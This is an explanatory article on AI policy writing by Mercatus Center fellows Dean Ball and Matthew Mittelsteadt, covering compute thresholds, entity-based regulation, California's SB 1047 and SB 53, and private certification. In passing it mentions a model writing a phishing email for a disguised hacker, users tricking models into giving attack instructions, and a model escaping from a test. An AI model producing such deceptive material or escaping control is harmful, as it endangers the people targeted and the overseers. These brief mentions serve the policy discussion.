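# Mercatus Center research on AI policy: Dean Ball, Matthew Mittelsteadt and others

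## The Mercatus Center and its writers on AI

The Mercatus Center is a research centre at George Mason University, in Virginia, that studies public policy from a free-market perspective. Between 2023 and 2025, two of its fellows, Matthew Mittelsteadt and Dean Ball, wrote papers, policy briefs and newsletter posts on how the United States should govern artificial intelligence. Both opposed rules that would single out AI models based on how much computing power went into them, or require developers to get official approval in advance. They wanted government to target harmful acts, whatever tool was used, and to become competent enough to respond when something goes wrong. Mercatus states on its papers that they are not official positions of the centre.

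Four terms recur in the dispute. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as a power of ten such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. *Licensing* means that a developer needs government approval before training or releasing a model. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Copies stay in circulation whatever the developer or a regulator later decides, so open-weight models are hard to control under almost any scheme.

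### The centre and its money

The Mercatus Center takes its name from the Latin for "market" and dates its founding to 1980. It is one of more than 90 centres at George Mason University, whose provost appoints its faculty director, but it is legally a separate non-profit and takes no money from the university or any government. Much of its work is academic, including support for more than 65 graduate students in the 2018–2019 school year. It names the economist Friedrich Hayek as one of its intellectual models. Hayek argued that the knowledge a society depends on is scattered among millions of people and that no central authority can gather it. Mercatus writing on AI often reflects this idea.

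AI policy was a small part of the Mercatus Center's work, and the centre was a fairly large organisation. In its *Form 990* (2025), the tax return for the year to August 2024, it reported $39.3 million in revenue, nearly all of it from contributions, and $44.8 million in spending. It spent $10.2 million on applied research, its heading for work on public policy problems. Contributions had fallen by almost half in four years, from $71.3 million.

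Most questions about Mercatus's money concern the industrialist Charles Koch. The Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group hostile to Koch's political spending, says Koch and Richard Fink founded Mercatus. It counts over $305 million that Koch foundations have given since 2005 to George Mason, Mercatus and the Institute for Humane Studies, a neighbouring organisation. That total doesn't show how much went to Mercatus.

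In its *Form 990-PF* for 2024, the Charles Koch Foundation reported giving $23,675,637 to the George Mason University Foundation, which raises and manages private gifts for the university, and nothing to Mercatus by name. Grantable's *Mercatus Center Inc*, a compilation of tax data, shows that the university's foundation gave Mercatus $24,613,914 for "program support" in the same year. No filing shows that the first sum was the source of the second. According to Grantable's *George Mason University Foundation Inc*, the university's foundation gave out $112.1 million in 2024, and Koch money has other uses on campus. The Charles Koch Foundation's *George Mason University Foundation Gift Agreement* (2018), for instance, set up seven years of support for the economics department. The Center for Media and Democracy tried to match just under $48 million of Koch grants to George Mason in 2023 with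 the published agreements, and could not account for most of the money.

The personal ties are easier to establish. The returns of both Mercatus and the Charles Koch Foundation list Brian Hooks as a director, and Fink sits on the Mercatus board.

No public record shows that any of this money paid for work on AI. The Koch foundation gave "general operating support" as the purpose of every grant on its 2024 list. Grantable's list of the 30 most recent grants to Mercatus, from all donors, doesn't mention AI; the stated purposes include housing research, conferences and student fellowships. But Mercatus could still have used unrestricted grants to pay people who work on AI. Another $6.15 million in 2024 came through Vanguard Charitable, a donor-advised fund that passes on its clients' gifts under its own name.

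Mercatus says its researchers choose their own projects and do no research for hire. Critics have a reason to doubt how independent George Mason University is of its donors. In 2018 the Associated Press reported, based on newly released documents, that the university had given the Charles Koch Foundation a say in hiring decisions in exchange for donations, according to DeSmog's *Mercatus Center, George Mason University*. Those documents predate Mercatus's AI fellows by years and prove nothing about them. Still, a donor who dislikes regulation doesn't need to dictate papers if the centre hires people who already share that view. That seems the more likely way for money to matter here, and it has no bearing on whether the papers are right.

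### Permissionless innovation

Mittelsteadt and Ball inherited the default of *permissionless innovation* from earlier Mercatus work on technology. Under this default, people may build and sell something new without asking first, and the state steps in once somebody can show harm. The opposite default, the precautionary principle, requires the developer to show that a product is safe before the public gets it, which is the rule for new medicines but has rarely been the rule for websites.

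If a company develops an AI system that drafts legal letters, a precautionary regulator would hold it back until there was satisfactory evidence of safety. Under the permissionless default, the company releases the system, and a client who loses a case over an invented citation sues. This approach harms some people whom a review would have protected. Precaution also harms people, but they are harder to find because people don't complain about lacking a tool that was never allowed to exist.

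Adam Thierer did the most to develop the idea at Mercatus, which published Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* in 2014. According to *Adam Thierer*, a short profile from the Improve the News Foundation, Thierer is now at the R Street Institute, another think tank, and still argues for the principle.

The case for the permissionless default is good where mistakes are small, visible and reparable, since courts and agencies can then learn from them. AI safety advocates answer that a frontier model might do irreparable damage, and that a rule requiring proof of harm would be of little use in that case. A defender of the default can accept this in principle, because the default allows restrictions when there is good evidence of danger. The two sides still have to settle what counts as good evidence about a model that nobody has built yet, and much of the dispute over AI regulation is about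 that question.

Tyler Cowen, a George Mason economist, is Mercatus's faculty director and chairs its board. In a March 2023 post on the blog *Marginal Revolution*, he called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, one of many futures that nobody can foresee, and favoured going ahead with AI.

### Mittelsteadt and the limits of technical expertise

Mercatus housed its AI policy work in its AI and Progress project, where Matthew Mittelsteadt was the technologist. His 2024 Mercatus staff profile lists degrees in economics, public administration and cybersecurity, and work ranging from the design of AI regulation to the protection of critical infrastructure. He wrote a newsletter, *Digital Spirits*, and in 2023 a primer, *Artificial Intelligence: An Introduction for Policymakers*. In comments to federal agencies, he urged a "sectoral approach", in which existing regulators handle AI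 in their own fields, such as medicine or aviation.

That preference rests partly on a view about who knows enough to govern AI. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) argued that Washington had deferred to computer scientists and Silicon Valley executives on AI, and that policy led by them alone would have blind spots. Two Senate hearings in May prompted the essay, which appeared that August in *Discourse*, a Mercatus magazine. At one hearing, senators sought answers from a panel of technologists that included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who proposed licensing for powerful models. Later that month, Pennsylvania legislators introduced a bill to study the proposal.

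Mittelsteadt supported the complaint by counting appointments. Only four of the 26 members of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, had non-technical backgrounds. He found none on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where every commissioner was a computer scientist, a Silicon Valley insider or an official from a technical agency. Yet AI affects labour markets, copyright, schools and hospitals, areas where people who build models have no special knowledge. He quoted Cowen's view that expertise on the wider implications "does not lie with the AI experts themselves."

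Mittelsteadt gave one example of how he thought the imbalance does damage. Congress had set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers outside the big companies, and required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts. The plan was a response to the economic concern that computing costs keep newcomers out of AI. The task force's 104-page report was mostly about how to build and administer the resource, and Mittelsteadt found only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. He added that market research suggests computing costs are not a major barrier to entry in most cases, so the experts may have carefully designed a solution to a problem that barely exists.

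The example is a good one, but it depends heavily on that last claim, which is more plausible for a start-up renting servers than for a university lab hoping to train a frontier model. Mittelsteadt was also careful not to call the task force a failure. The deference he complained of is right on some questions. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a power company's network is mostly a technical matter, on which an economist has no special expertise. His objection applies when someone who understands the model goes on to recommend a licensing agency, because knowing how a system works is poor preparation for judging how an agency will behave or how its rules will affect competition.

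Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist himself, was not hostile to technical staff. He cited a survey in which 87 percent of government leaders reported significant gaps in their agencies' AI resources, and he wanted those gaps filled. He recommended that Congress stop requiring leaders by law to have technical credentials, and that agencies train the generalists they already have. He pointed to the State Department, which was testing assignments in which diplomats spend several years on one technology and earn credit towards promotion.

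Mittelsteadt left for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, which announced the appointment in a news release of 20 February 2025, *New Cybersecurity and AI Scholar Joins Cato*. Cato's staff profile, *Matt Mittelsteadt*, also lists quantum computing and international trade in technology as subjects. Mercatus now describes both Mittelsteadt and Ball as former fellows. Others at the centre had also worked on AI. The Mercatus Center's *Latest work in Artificial Intelligences*, a listing from April 2024, includes a primer on AI and antitrust law and a piece from a newsletter on the labour market.

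### Ball, from Mercatus to OpenAI

Ball is close to the kind of expert Mittelsteadt had asked for. He has a degree in history and came to AI from state and local policy. He worked first at the Manhattan Institute, then ran the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation, and later managed a research programme for state and local governments at Stanford's Hoover Institution. He joined Mercatus in 2024. *Dean W. Ball*, his Mercatus staff profile, lists papers on deepfakes, on training workers to apply AI and on automated materials science, several of them for state legislators. In 2024 he also opposed SB 1047, a contested California bill on the safety duties of frontier developers.

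In 2025 Ball moved to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser. In *Biography*, a page on his website, he describes himself as the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 policy programme. While in government he co-chaired the steering committee for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, the project whose planners Mittelsteadt had criticised for knowing too little economics.

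After leaving the White House, Ball became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank focused on technology and government. Readers of the Mercatus papers might not expect some of his other roles, such as advising METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, reported in June that Ball would join OpenAI on 6 July to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, under the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The team studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and how AI companies, governments and society relate to one another. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile from August, gives Ball's title as head of Strategic Futures and lists a continuing non-resident fellowship at the Foundation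 for American Innovation. Since July 2026, Ball has worked for one of the companies that frontier AI rules would bind, so readers may fairly give less weight to what he writes about those rules after that date, but not to the earlier Mercatus papers.

Ball wrote a newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, through most of these moves. He started it before joining Mercatus and continued it after leaving, so a post from 2024 may be the work of a Mercatus fellow, but one from early 2026 is not. Even during the fellowship, the newsletter was not clearly separate from his Mercatus work. Mercatus listed some posts on its own site as expert commentary, under a separate heading from his research papers and policy briefs. These included a two-part essay on AI liability and a piece on the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body then responsible for testing advanced models.

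## Compute thresholds and the proposal to regulate companies instead

A *compute threshold* is a legal rule that applies to an AI model once its training compute passes a set number. It is meant to pick out the few models that might be dangerous without testing all the others. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the number at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models of biological sequences such as DNA. Above the threshold, a company had to notify the government, report how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep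 the model secure.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024), both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, write that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 chips running for a year. Heim and Koessler estimate the cost at about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices, compared with $7 million for 10^25 operations.

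### Ball's case against thresholds

Ball set out his objections in April 2024, the year he joined Mercatus, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He began with James C. Scott's argument in *Seeing Like a State* that governments can't manage a complicated reality directly, so they impose simple measures on it. Rulers in post-revolutionary France, for example, replaced varied local units with standard ones such as the kilogram. When generative AI surprised Western governments in 2022, they needed a simple measure for AI too, and training compute was a number they could write into law. Ball objected to this measure, though not to simple measures in general, because he thought it would not keep its meaning for long.

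AI developers pay for every computing operation, so they already want to use fewer. Ball compared compute with the size of a bank, which determines how strictly American law regulates the bank. Banks generally want to grow, so few will shrink to escape the rules. A compute threshold gives AI developers one more reason to economise, though probably not an important one, since a developer that can save tens of millions of dollars already has a strong incentive.

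As training becomes more efficient, developers can produce the same capability using an amount of compute below a fixed threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, and efficiency improves sixfold a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A developer would need about 1.7 × 10^25 operations to produce the same capability after one year, and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two. After roughly 15 months, an equally dangerous model would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

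Ball's own examples were weaker than this arithmetic. Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, had released a model that beat the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. But a developer can train a small model for longer, on more data, so fewer parameters don't necessarily mean less training compute. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had merged existing open models into a better one with very little new training, but other developers had already used compute to train the originals.

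Ball then described two options for legislators and disliked both. They can keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, so that it covers only the largest companies. But smaller developers would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute and escape the rule, while the largest companies, in his view, already took safety seriously and tested their models. Or legislators can leave the threshold alone, and a rule aimed at a handful of companies comes to cover much of the industry as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, the $70 million training run would cost just under $10 million after six years. A fixed threshold can also miss capable models built with new methods while covering ordinary companies that train large but unremarkable ones.

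Instead of thresholds, Ball wanted legislators to work out how existing law applied to AI and amend it where necessary. He also wanted federal agencies to speed up voluntary standards for testing models. But he was willing to keep reporting requirements at the frontier "to give policymakers some peace of mind." This was a substantial concession, because reporting was most of what the Biden order required.

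### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accepted much of what Ball said about compute but still defended thresholds. They called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute reduces a model's *loss*, roughly its error in predicting text. Lower loss usually means more capability, and more capability usually means more risk, but none of these links is exact.

They valued compute thresholds for their convenience. A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design and the amount of data before training begins, early enough for a regulator to require protection against theft. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Because compute costs money, a high enough threshold leaves out start-ups and universities. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to danger, but they are expensive and can't be run until the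 model exists.

Heim and Koessler therefore wanted to use the threshold only as an "initial filter". A developer whose model crossed it would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer had to adopt. Regulators could require a few precautions earlier, provided the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

They distinguished improvements in training efficiency from attempts to evade the threshold. A developer that stays under the threshold by using less compute with the same training method gets a worse model. This is a good answer to the worry about evasion, but Ball's main point was about efficiency improvements, and they largely conceded that problem. They thought regulators would have to update the threshold, and saw reasons to lower it, because the same capability now takes less compute, or raise it, to spare smaller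 developers and models that had proved harmless.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an October 2024 essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, proposed a practical way to use the filter. Regulators would set the threshold between GPT-4 and its expected successor, and require every model above it to be tested for help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the ability to self-replicate. If the tests found nothing, regulators would raise the threshold. According to the essay, the alternative was to test every new model, which would crush start-ups. This argument is persuasive against anyone who wants compulsory testing but dislikes compute thresholds. It is weaker against Ball, whose proposed voluntary standards would spare start-ups anyway. The underlying disagreement was over whether the government should require anyone to look for dangerous capabilities before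 there is evidence of harm.

### Reasoning models and the trouble with counting

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained it to do this with *reinforcement learning*, a method that rewards a model for good outputs. Its answers improve when it uses more computing power to produce them, which training compute doesn't include.

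Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, made o1 central to their case against compute thresholds. Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. Ball wrote his part before he entered government, but the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the paper in July 2025, when he was working at the White House. Their best evidence was o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1 that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding and was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A few months later, o3-mini matched o1 in both subjects, and it was probably below that threshold too. Coding ability matters because it is closely related to the ability to attack computer systems.

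Transformer had anticipated the objection and suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for answering questions. Alternatively, it said, a law could cover any model that cost enough to train or matched the capabilities of models above the compute threshold. The essay conceded that this was "a bit of a fudge".

Counting more kinds of compute leads to the difficulties that Ball and Ramakrishnan listed. If one model writes practice problems for another, does the compute spent writing them count? Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so does the repeated work count twice? A model that keeps learning after release might never finish training. If a covered model discovers a better design, should the law also cover a new model that uses it and needs far less compute? Legislators could answer these questions, but states might disagree, and developers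 would have reason to prefer whichever method kept them under the threshold.

Heim and Koessler suggested a simpler solution, counting only *pre-training*, the first and usually by far the largest stage. Later stages typically added about 1 percent, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that by 2025 industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 percent of the total, and that many expected the share to grow. A law can still define pre-training compute precisely, but that number leaves out a growing share of the work that makes a model capable.

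### How a company-based trigger would work

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed *entity-based regulation*, in which the law applies to a company because of its own features. American financial regulation often works this way. A bank's products change constantly and their safety depends on how the bank runs its affairs, so regulators supervise the bank. By contrast, drug regulators approve individual products, which stay much the same once they leave the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought AI developers were more like banks than drug makers.

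Their sample statute would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. Only spending on general-purpose models would count, meaning models intended to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above a typical human level. A carmaker's spending on software to recognise pedestrians would not count, even if it ran to billions. They offered the $1 billion figure as an illustration, and said legislators could count spending on compute alone. They estimated that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

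Once a company crosses the threshold, the law can deal with dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. Regulating companies also avoids arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one. The company would report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found in its models, and again before a major decision, such as a release that greatly increased what its systems could do.

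Ball and Ramakrishnan left open how strict the rules should be. They described a range from public disclosure, through compulsory risk officers and outside auditors, to the licences and continuous inspections that nuclear plants face. A company-based law could therefore be much stricter than the model-based laws Ball had opposed.

Ball's 2024 objection to compute thresholds has less force against his own proposal to use a company's total research spending, although that is also a cost. A developer that learns to train a model for half the price will often use the savings to train a bigger model or run more experiments, and one that wants to stay at the frontier can't easily cut its total budget. A revenue test would fit his reasoning better, because companies want more revenue, but it would miss a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet.

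Ball and Ramakrishnan addressed two objections. The first was that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. They replied that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that such a split would be easy to spot with so few frontier developers. The second was that dangerous capabilities might spread to many developers behind the frontier. They admitted that they had no "very good answer" to this, but favoured heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They thought strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models might become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

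The second objection is serious. Suppose a small firm spends $20 million training a model that turns out to be good at helping novices make pathogens. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that buys about 2.9 × 10^25 operations. Neither the $1 billion trigger nor a threshold of 10^26 operations would apply. The EU's threshold would, and it would require an evaluation, which might reveal the problem. For this kind of danger, a low compute threshold works better than a company-based rule, though it also covers many harmless models.

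The company-based rule also covers a large firm that spends $2 billion a year on general-purpose models, even if none of them ever does anything alarming. If the rule requires only disclosure, the expense is trivial for a company of that size, and the public learns that somebody looked for dangers and found none. If it requires nuclear-style inspection, the firm bears a heavy burden for little benefit. The case for a company-based trigger is therefore strongest when its duties are light.

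Ball's two texts are also in tension. In 2024 he complained that a rising threshold would cover only the largest companies and do "little to ensure safety", because others would soon catch up. A year later he proposed a law that would cover only the largest companies. The change makes sense if the law has a different purpose. He and Ramakrishnan wanted regulation, for the time being, mainly to help the public and the government understand the risks, and new risks are likely to appear first at the companies with the most advanced systems. But his earlier complaint would still apply if the law were expected to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

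### What the states adopted

The first state laws combined the two approaches. California's SB 53, from September 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its most demanding duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*, and also keeps a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan had called such hybrids a sensible intermediate step.

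The revenue test addresses half of Ball's 2024 argument. As computing gets cheaper, small companies may cross the threshold of 10^26 operations, but they will avoid the heaviest duties until their revenue is high. The test does not address capable models below the threshold, because revenue matters only once a developer has crossed it.

Anthropic, one of the leading developers, now makes such models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov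 pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

If they did, the company still meets California's compute test, since one large training run is enough, but duties tied to releasing a frontier model would not apply to the Claude models below the threshold. This is good evidence for Ball's claim that 10^26 would stop marking the frontier, but weaker evidence against the EU's lower threshold, which many of the same models may well exceed. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that a company's total compute may remain informative even when a single model's compute isn't.

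Lowering the threshold brings back the other half of Ball's problem, which is that the rules can then cover start-ups. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill that would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. He attributed the draft to Anthropic and warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that such a model would cost $7 million, which many start-ups could already afford. A revenue test like California's would exempt most of them.

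California's procedure for revising its definitions is slow. Legislators removed a provision letting the attorney general change, by regulation, which developers the law covers, according to a California Assembly analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and the legislature decides whether to make them. The department's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, lists criteria for the review: developers should be able to tell before training whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Heim and Koessler had praised compute for the same qualities. Revenue has them too, but a direct test of dangerous capabilities is complicated and can't be done until the model exists.

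## Licensing and developer liability: the dispute with AI safety advocates

The debate over advance approval turned to the wording of a specific bill in February 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and others likely to perform about as well. It required developers to ask, before training such a model, whether they could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability. This meant a capability that would make it much easier to cause one of the disasters listed in the bill, including mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

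A developer that could rule out such a capability would certify this under penalty of perjury and be exempt from most of the bill's other duties. One that couldn't would still be free to train the model, but would have to guard against theft, be able to shut the model down, follow outside safety guidance, and hold off if an unreasonable risk remained. A new Frontier Model Division would supervise developers and charge them fees. Developers would certify themselves and no official would have to approve a model, so this was not licensing in the strict sense.

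Legislators narrowed the bill over the summer, partly on advice from Anthropic. The August version applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, or $10 million to adapt from another covered model. Developers had to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, publish a safety plan and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could sue those that did not. A Board of Frontier Models replaced the division.

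Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, after 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

### Ball's objections and the replies

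Ball's main objection was that nobody can rule out misuse of a general-purpose tool, least of all before building it. He made the case in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, which he posted on Hyperdimensional the week the bill appeared. He worked at the Hoover Institution at the time but was not writing on its behalf. In his example, a hacker with poor English claims to be the IT director of a wastewater treatment plant and asks a language model for an email telling all employees to reset their passwords. The hacker then only has to add a malicious link to the fluent message and fake the sender's address. GPT-4 wrote the email when Ball tried the request, and it had no way to detect the fraud. Ball added that Apple can't guarantee that nobody will do serious harm with a MacBook it hasn't built yet.

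Supporters of the bill replied that it didn't require a guarantee. Under its text, a capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model." A phishing email doesn't meet that standard, since a weaker model or a human accomplice could write it. But a model that finds flaws in a plant's control software might well meet it, and its developer couldn't know before training how well every plant in the country had secured its systems.

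The switch to reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases, dealt with much of this, because it weighs the burden of a precaution against the risk. Ball, by then at Mercatus, was not satisfied. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he asked readers to imagine a law from 1984, the year of the first Macintosh, that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm people did with their machines. The amended bill was much narrower, since a developer would be liable only if it had been careless and its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm.

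Ball also read two other parts of the bill too harshly. In February he wrote that a developer who wrongly certified a model as safe would be guilty of a felony. But perjury requires a statement that the signer knows to be false, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. In August he objected that "critical harm" included giving precise instructions for a cyberattack on infrastructure, and that users could trick nearly any model into giving them. But the bill covered such an attack only if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and it excluded information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

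He had a stronger argument about which developers the original bill would cover. He expected that as training became more efficient, start-ups would build models that matched the 2024 frontier and fall under the bill. Supporters pointed out that no open-weight model then available qualified, and that people who merely adapted someone else's model had no duties. That fairly described 2024 but did not address his concern about later years. The $100 million minimum cost addressed it better, because it would have excluded cheaper models however capable they became. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations suggests that the cost threshold was already stricter than the compute threshold.

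Ball also complained that the bill required developers to meet safety standards that did not exist. The first version required them to follow all relevant guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the state, standards bodies and recognised experts, and he wondered what would happen when these sources disagreed. Supporters thought a duty of reasonable care solved the problem, since developers could work out the details and improve on them. A flexible duty makes sense when nobody knows the best practice yet, but a developer may not find out what it required until a court rules on a disaster.

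Ball expected the regulator to lack expertise and to face pressure from groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors. Supporters answered that the bill dealt only with catastrophes and that the new board could never lower the $100 million minimum. Ball replied that even the board's non-binding guidelines would become rules. The bill was vetoed, so this prediction was not tested in California.

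Open-weight models were the hardest case because anyone can remove their safeguards, often cheaply, which leaves developers fewer ways to show reasonable care. The amended bill allowed for this by limiting its shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. But its supporters accepted that once models became dangerous enough, the duty of care might stop companies from publishing the parameters. Ball considered this a serious drawback, while supporters thought it was what the bill was meant to do.

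The dispute reflected an old disagreement about how much evidence policymakers need before they regulate. Ball wrote that policy "should react to known facts", and that a warning from a scientist as eminent as Geoffrey Hinton was a kind of evidence but nowhere near enough. *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a later bill, quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which took the opposite view that rules made only after concrete harm will almost certainly come too late.

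Ball said he would change his mind if AI became so capable that releasing it without compulsory testing was "wildly irresponsible", and a company might publish a dangerous model's parameters anyway. He conceded that something like the amended SB 1047 would then be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms", but he didn't believe this was yet the case. His concession makes the dispute look much more about timing than his earlier post had suggested.

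### Common ground on transparency

Later in 2024, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who was far more worried about advanced AI, proposed four requirements for frontier developers, centred on transparency and protection for whistleblowers. They discussed the plan in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Disclosure was easier for them to agree on because the public would learn of any real danger earlier, and developers would lose little if there was none.

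Ball supported SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, in 2025, after reasoning models had appeared. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't include the duty of care that Ball had fought. The San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for events that injure or kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

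Ball's views on the need for new rules changed more than his support for a mild law suggests. In February 2024, he responded to concerns about catastrophic misuse by pointing out that the disasters listed in SB 1047 were already illegal. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that free societies have a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse of brand-new capabilities. He also wrote that even well-designed rules on the uses of AI would not be enough, which put him at odds with Newsom's reason for the veto.

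### Private certification in exchange for immunity

Ball wrote the paper in April 2025, while he was a fellow at both Mercatus and Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI. He still opposed relying on tort liability, the law that lets injured people sue those who wronged them. He acknowledged that tort liability probably already applied to AI developers, so the veto of SB 1047 had not freed them from it.

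Ball argued against developer liability on the grounds that AI is a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and a fraud victim can't sue the phone company for carrying the call. He imagined pre-rational humans discovering a spring whose water gives people intelligence. If the seller of the water were liable for everything its drinkers ever did, he argued, nobody would sell it. He also objected on practical grounds that lawyers tend to sue whoever has the most money and that only about half of what defendants pay reaches the victims.

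The comparison with electricity has a weakness. A power company can't tell a burglar's drill from a carpenter's, but an AI company can often see what a customer is asking for and refuse the request. Ball himself listed monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards frontier developers should adopt. The comparison fits open-weight models better, because their developers usually can't see how people use them.

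Ball proposed replacing lawsuits over misuse with a system of private certification. A legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies that had technical skill and were independent of the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards, certify developers that chose to join and met the standards, and audit them once a year. In exchange, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort for harm that a user caused by misusing its models.

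The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, such as fraud by a model that escaped from a test. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

A private body could withdraw the certificate of a developer that broke the rules. The commission could revoke the licence of a negligent private body, and every developer that body had certified would lose its immunity at once. Ball intended this to prevent a race to the bottom, because if all the developers joined the most lenient certifier, one company's disaster could end the others' immunity.

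Suppose a criminal uses a certified company's model to write software that shuts down a hospital. Under ordinary negligence law, the hospital could try to show that the company was careless about safeguards. Under Ball's system, the hospital would have to prove something like recklessness or gross negligence. Otherwise it could sue only the criminal, who may be abroad or impossible to identify.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee made this objection to SB 813, a 2025 bill based on the same idea. It argued that immunity weakens the incentive to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses that aren't their fault. It also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers, and that applicants would audit their own independence. The bill protected developers more than Ball's plan did, because a certified company lost its immunity only for intentional misconduct.

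Ball responded to the worry about incentives by arguing that annual audits would make developers careful before anything went wrong, which is plausible if the auditors are good. His plan offered less to victims. It included no compensation fund, although he praised the federal scheme for vaccine injuries, which delivers an estimated 85 percent of its money to injured people. He also suggested weaker versions of the immunity. For example, it could end above $500 million in damage, or a certificate could create only a presumption of reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. The presumption would meet much of the committee's objection, but Ball thought some developers might not join in exchange for such limited protection.

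Newsom signed a later version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and a companion law to register auditors. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua. Neither report mentions immunity from lawsuits, which had been the main reason for developers to join Ball's system.

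### The improvised licensing of 2026

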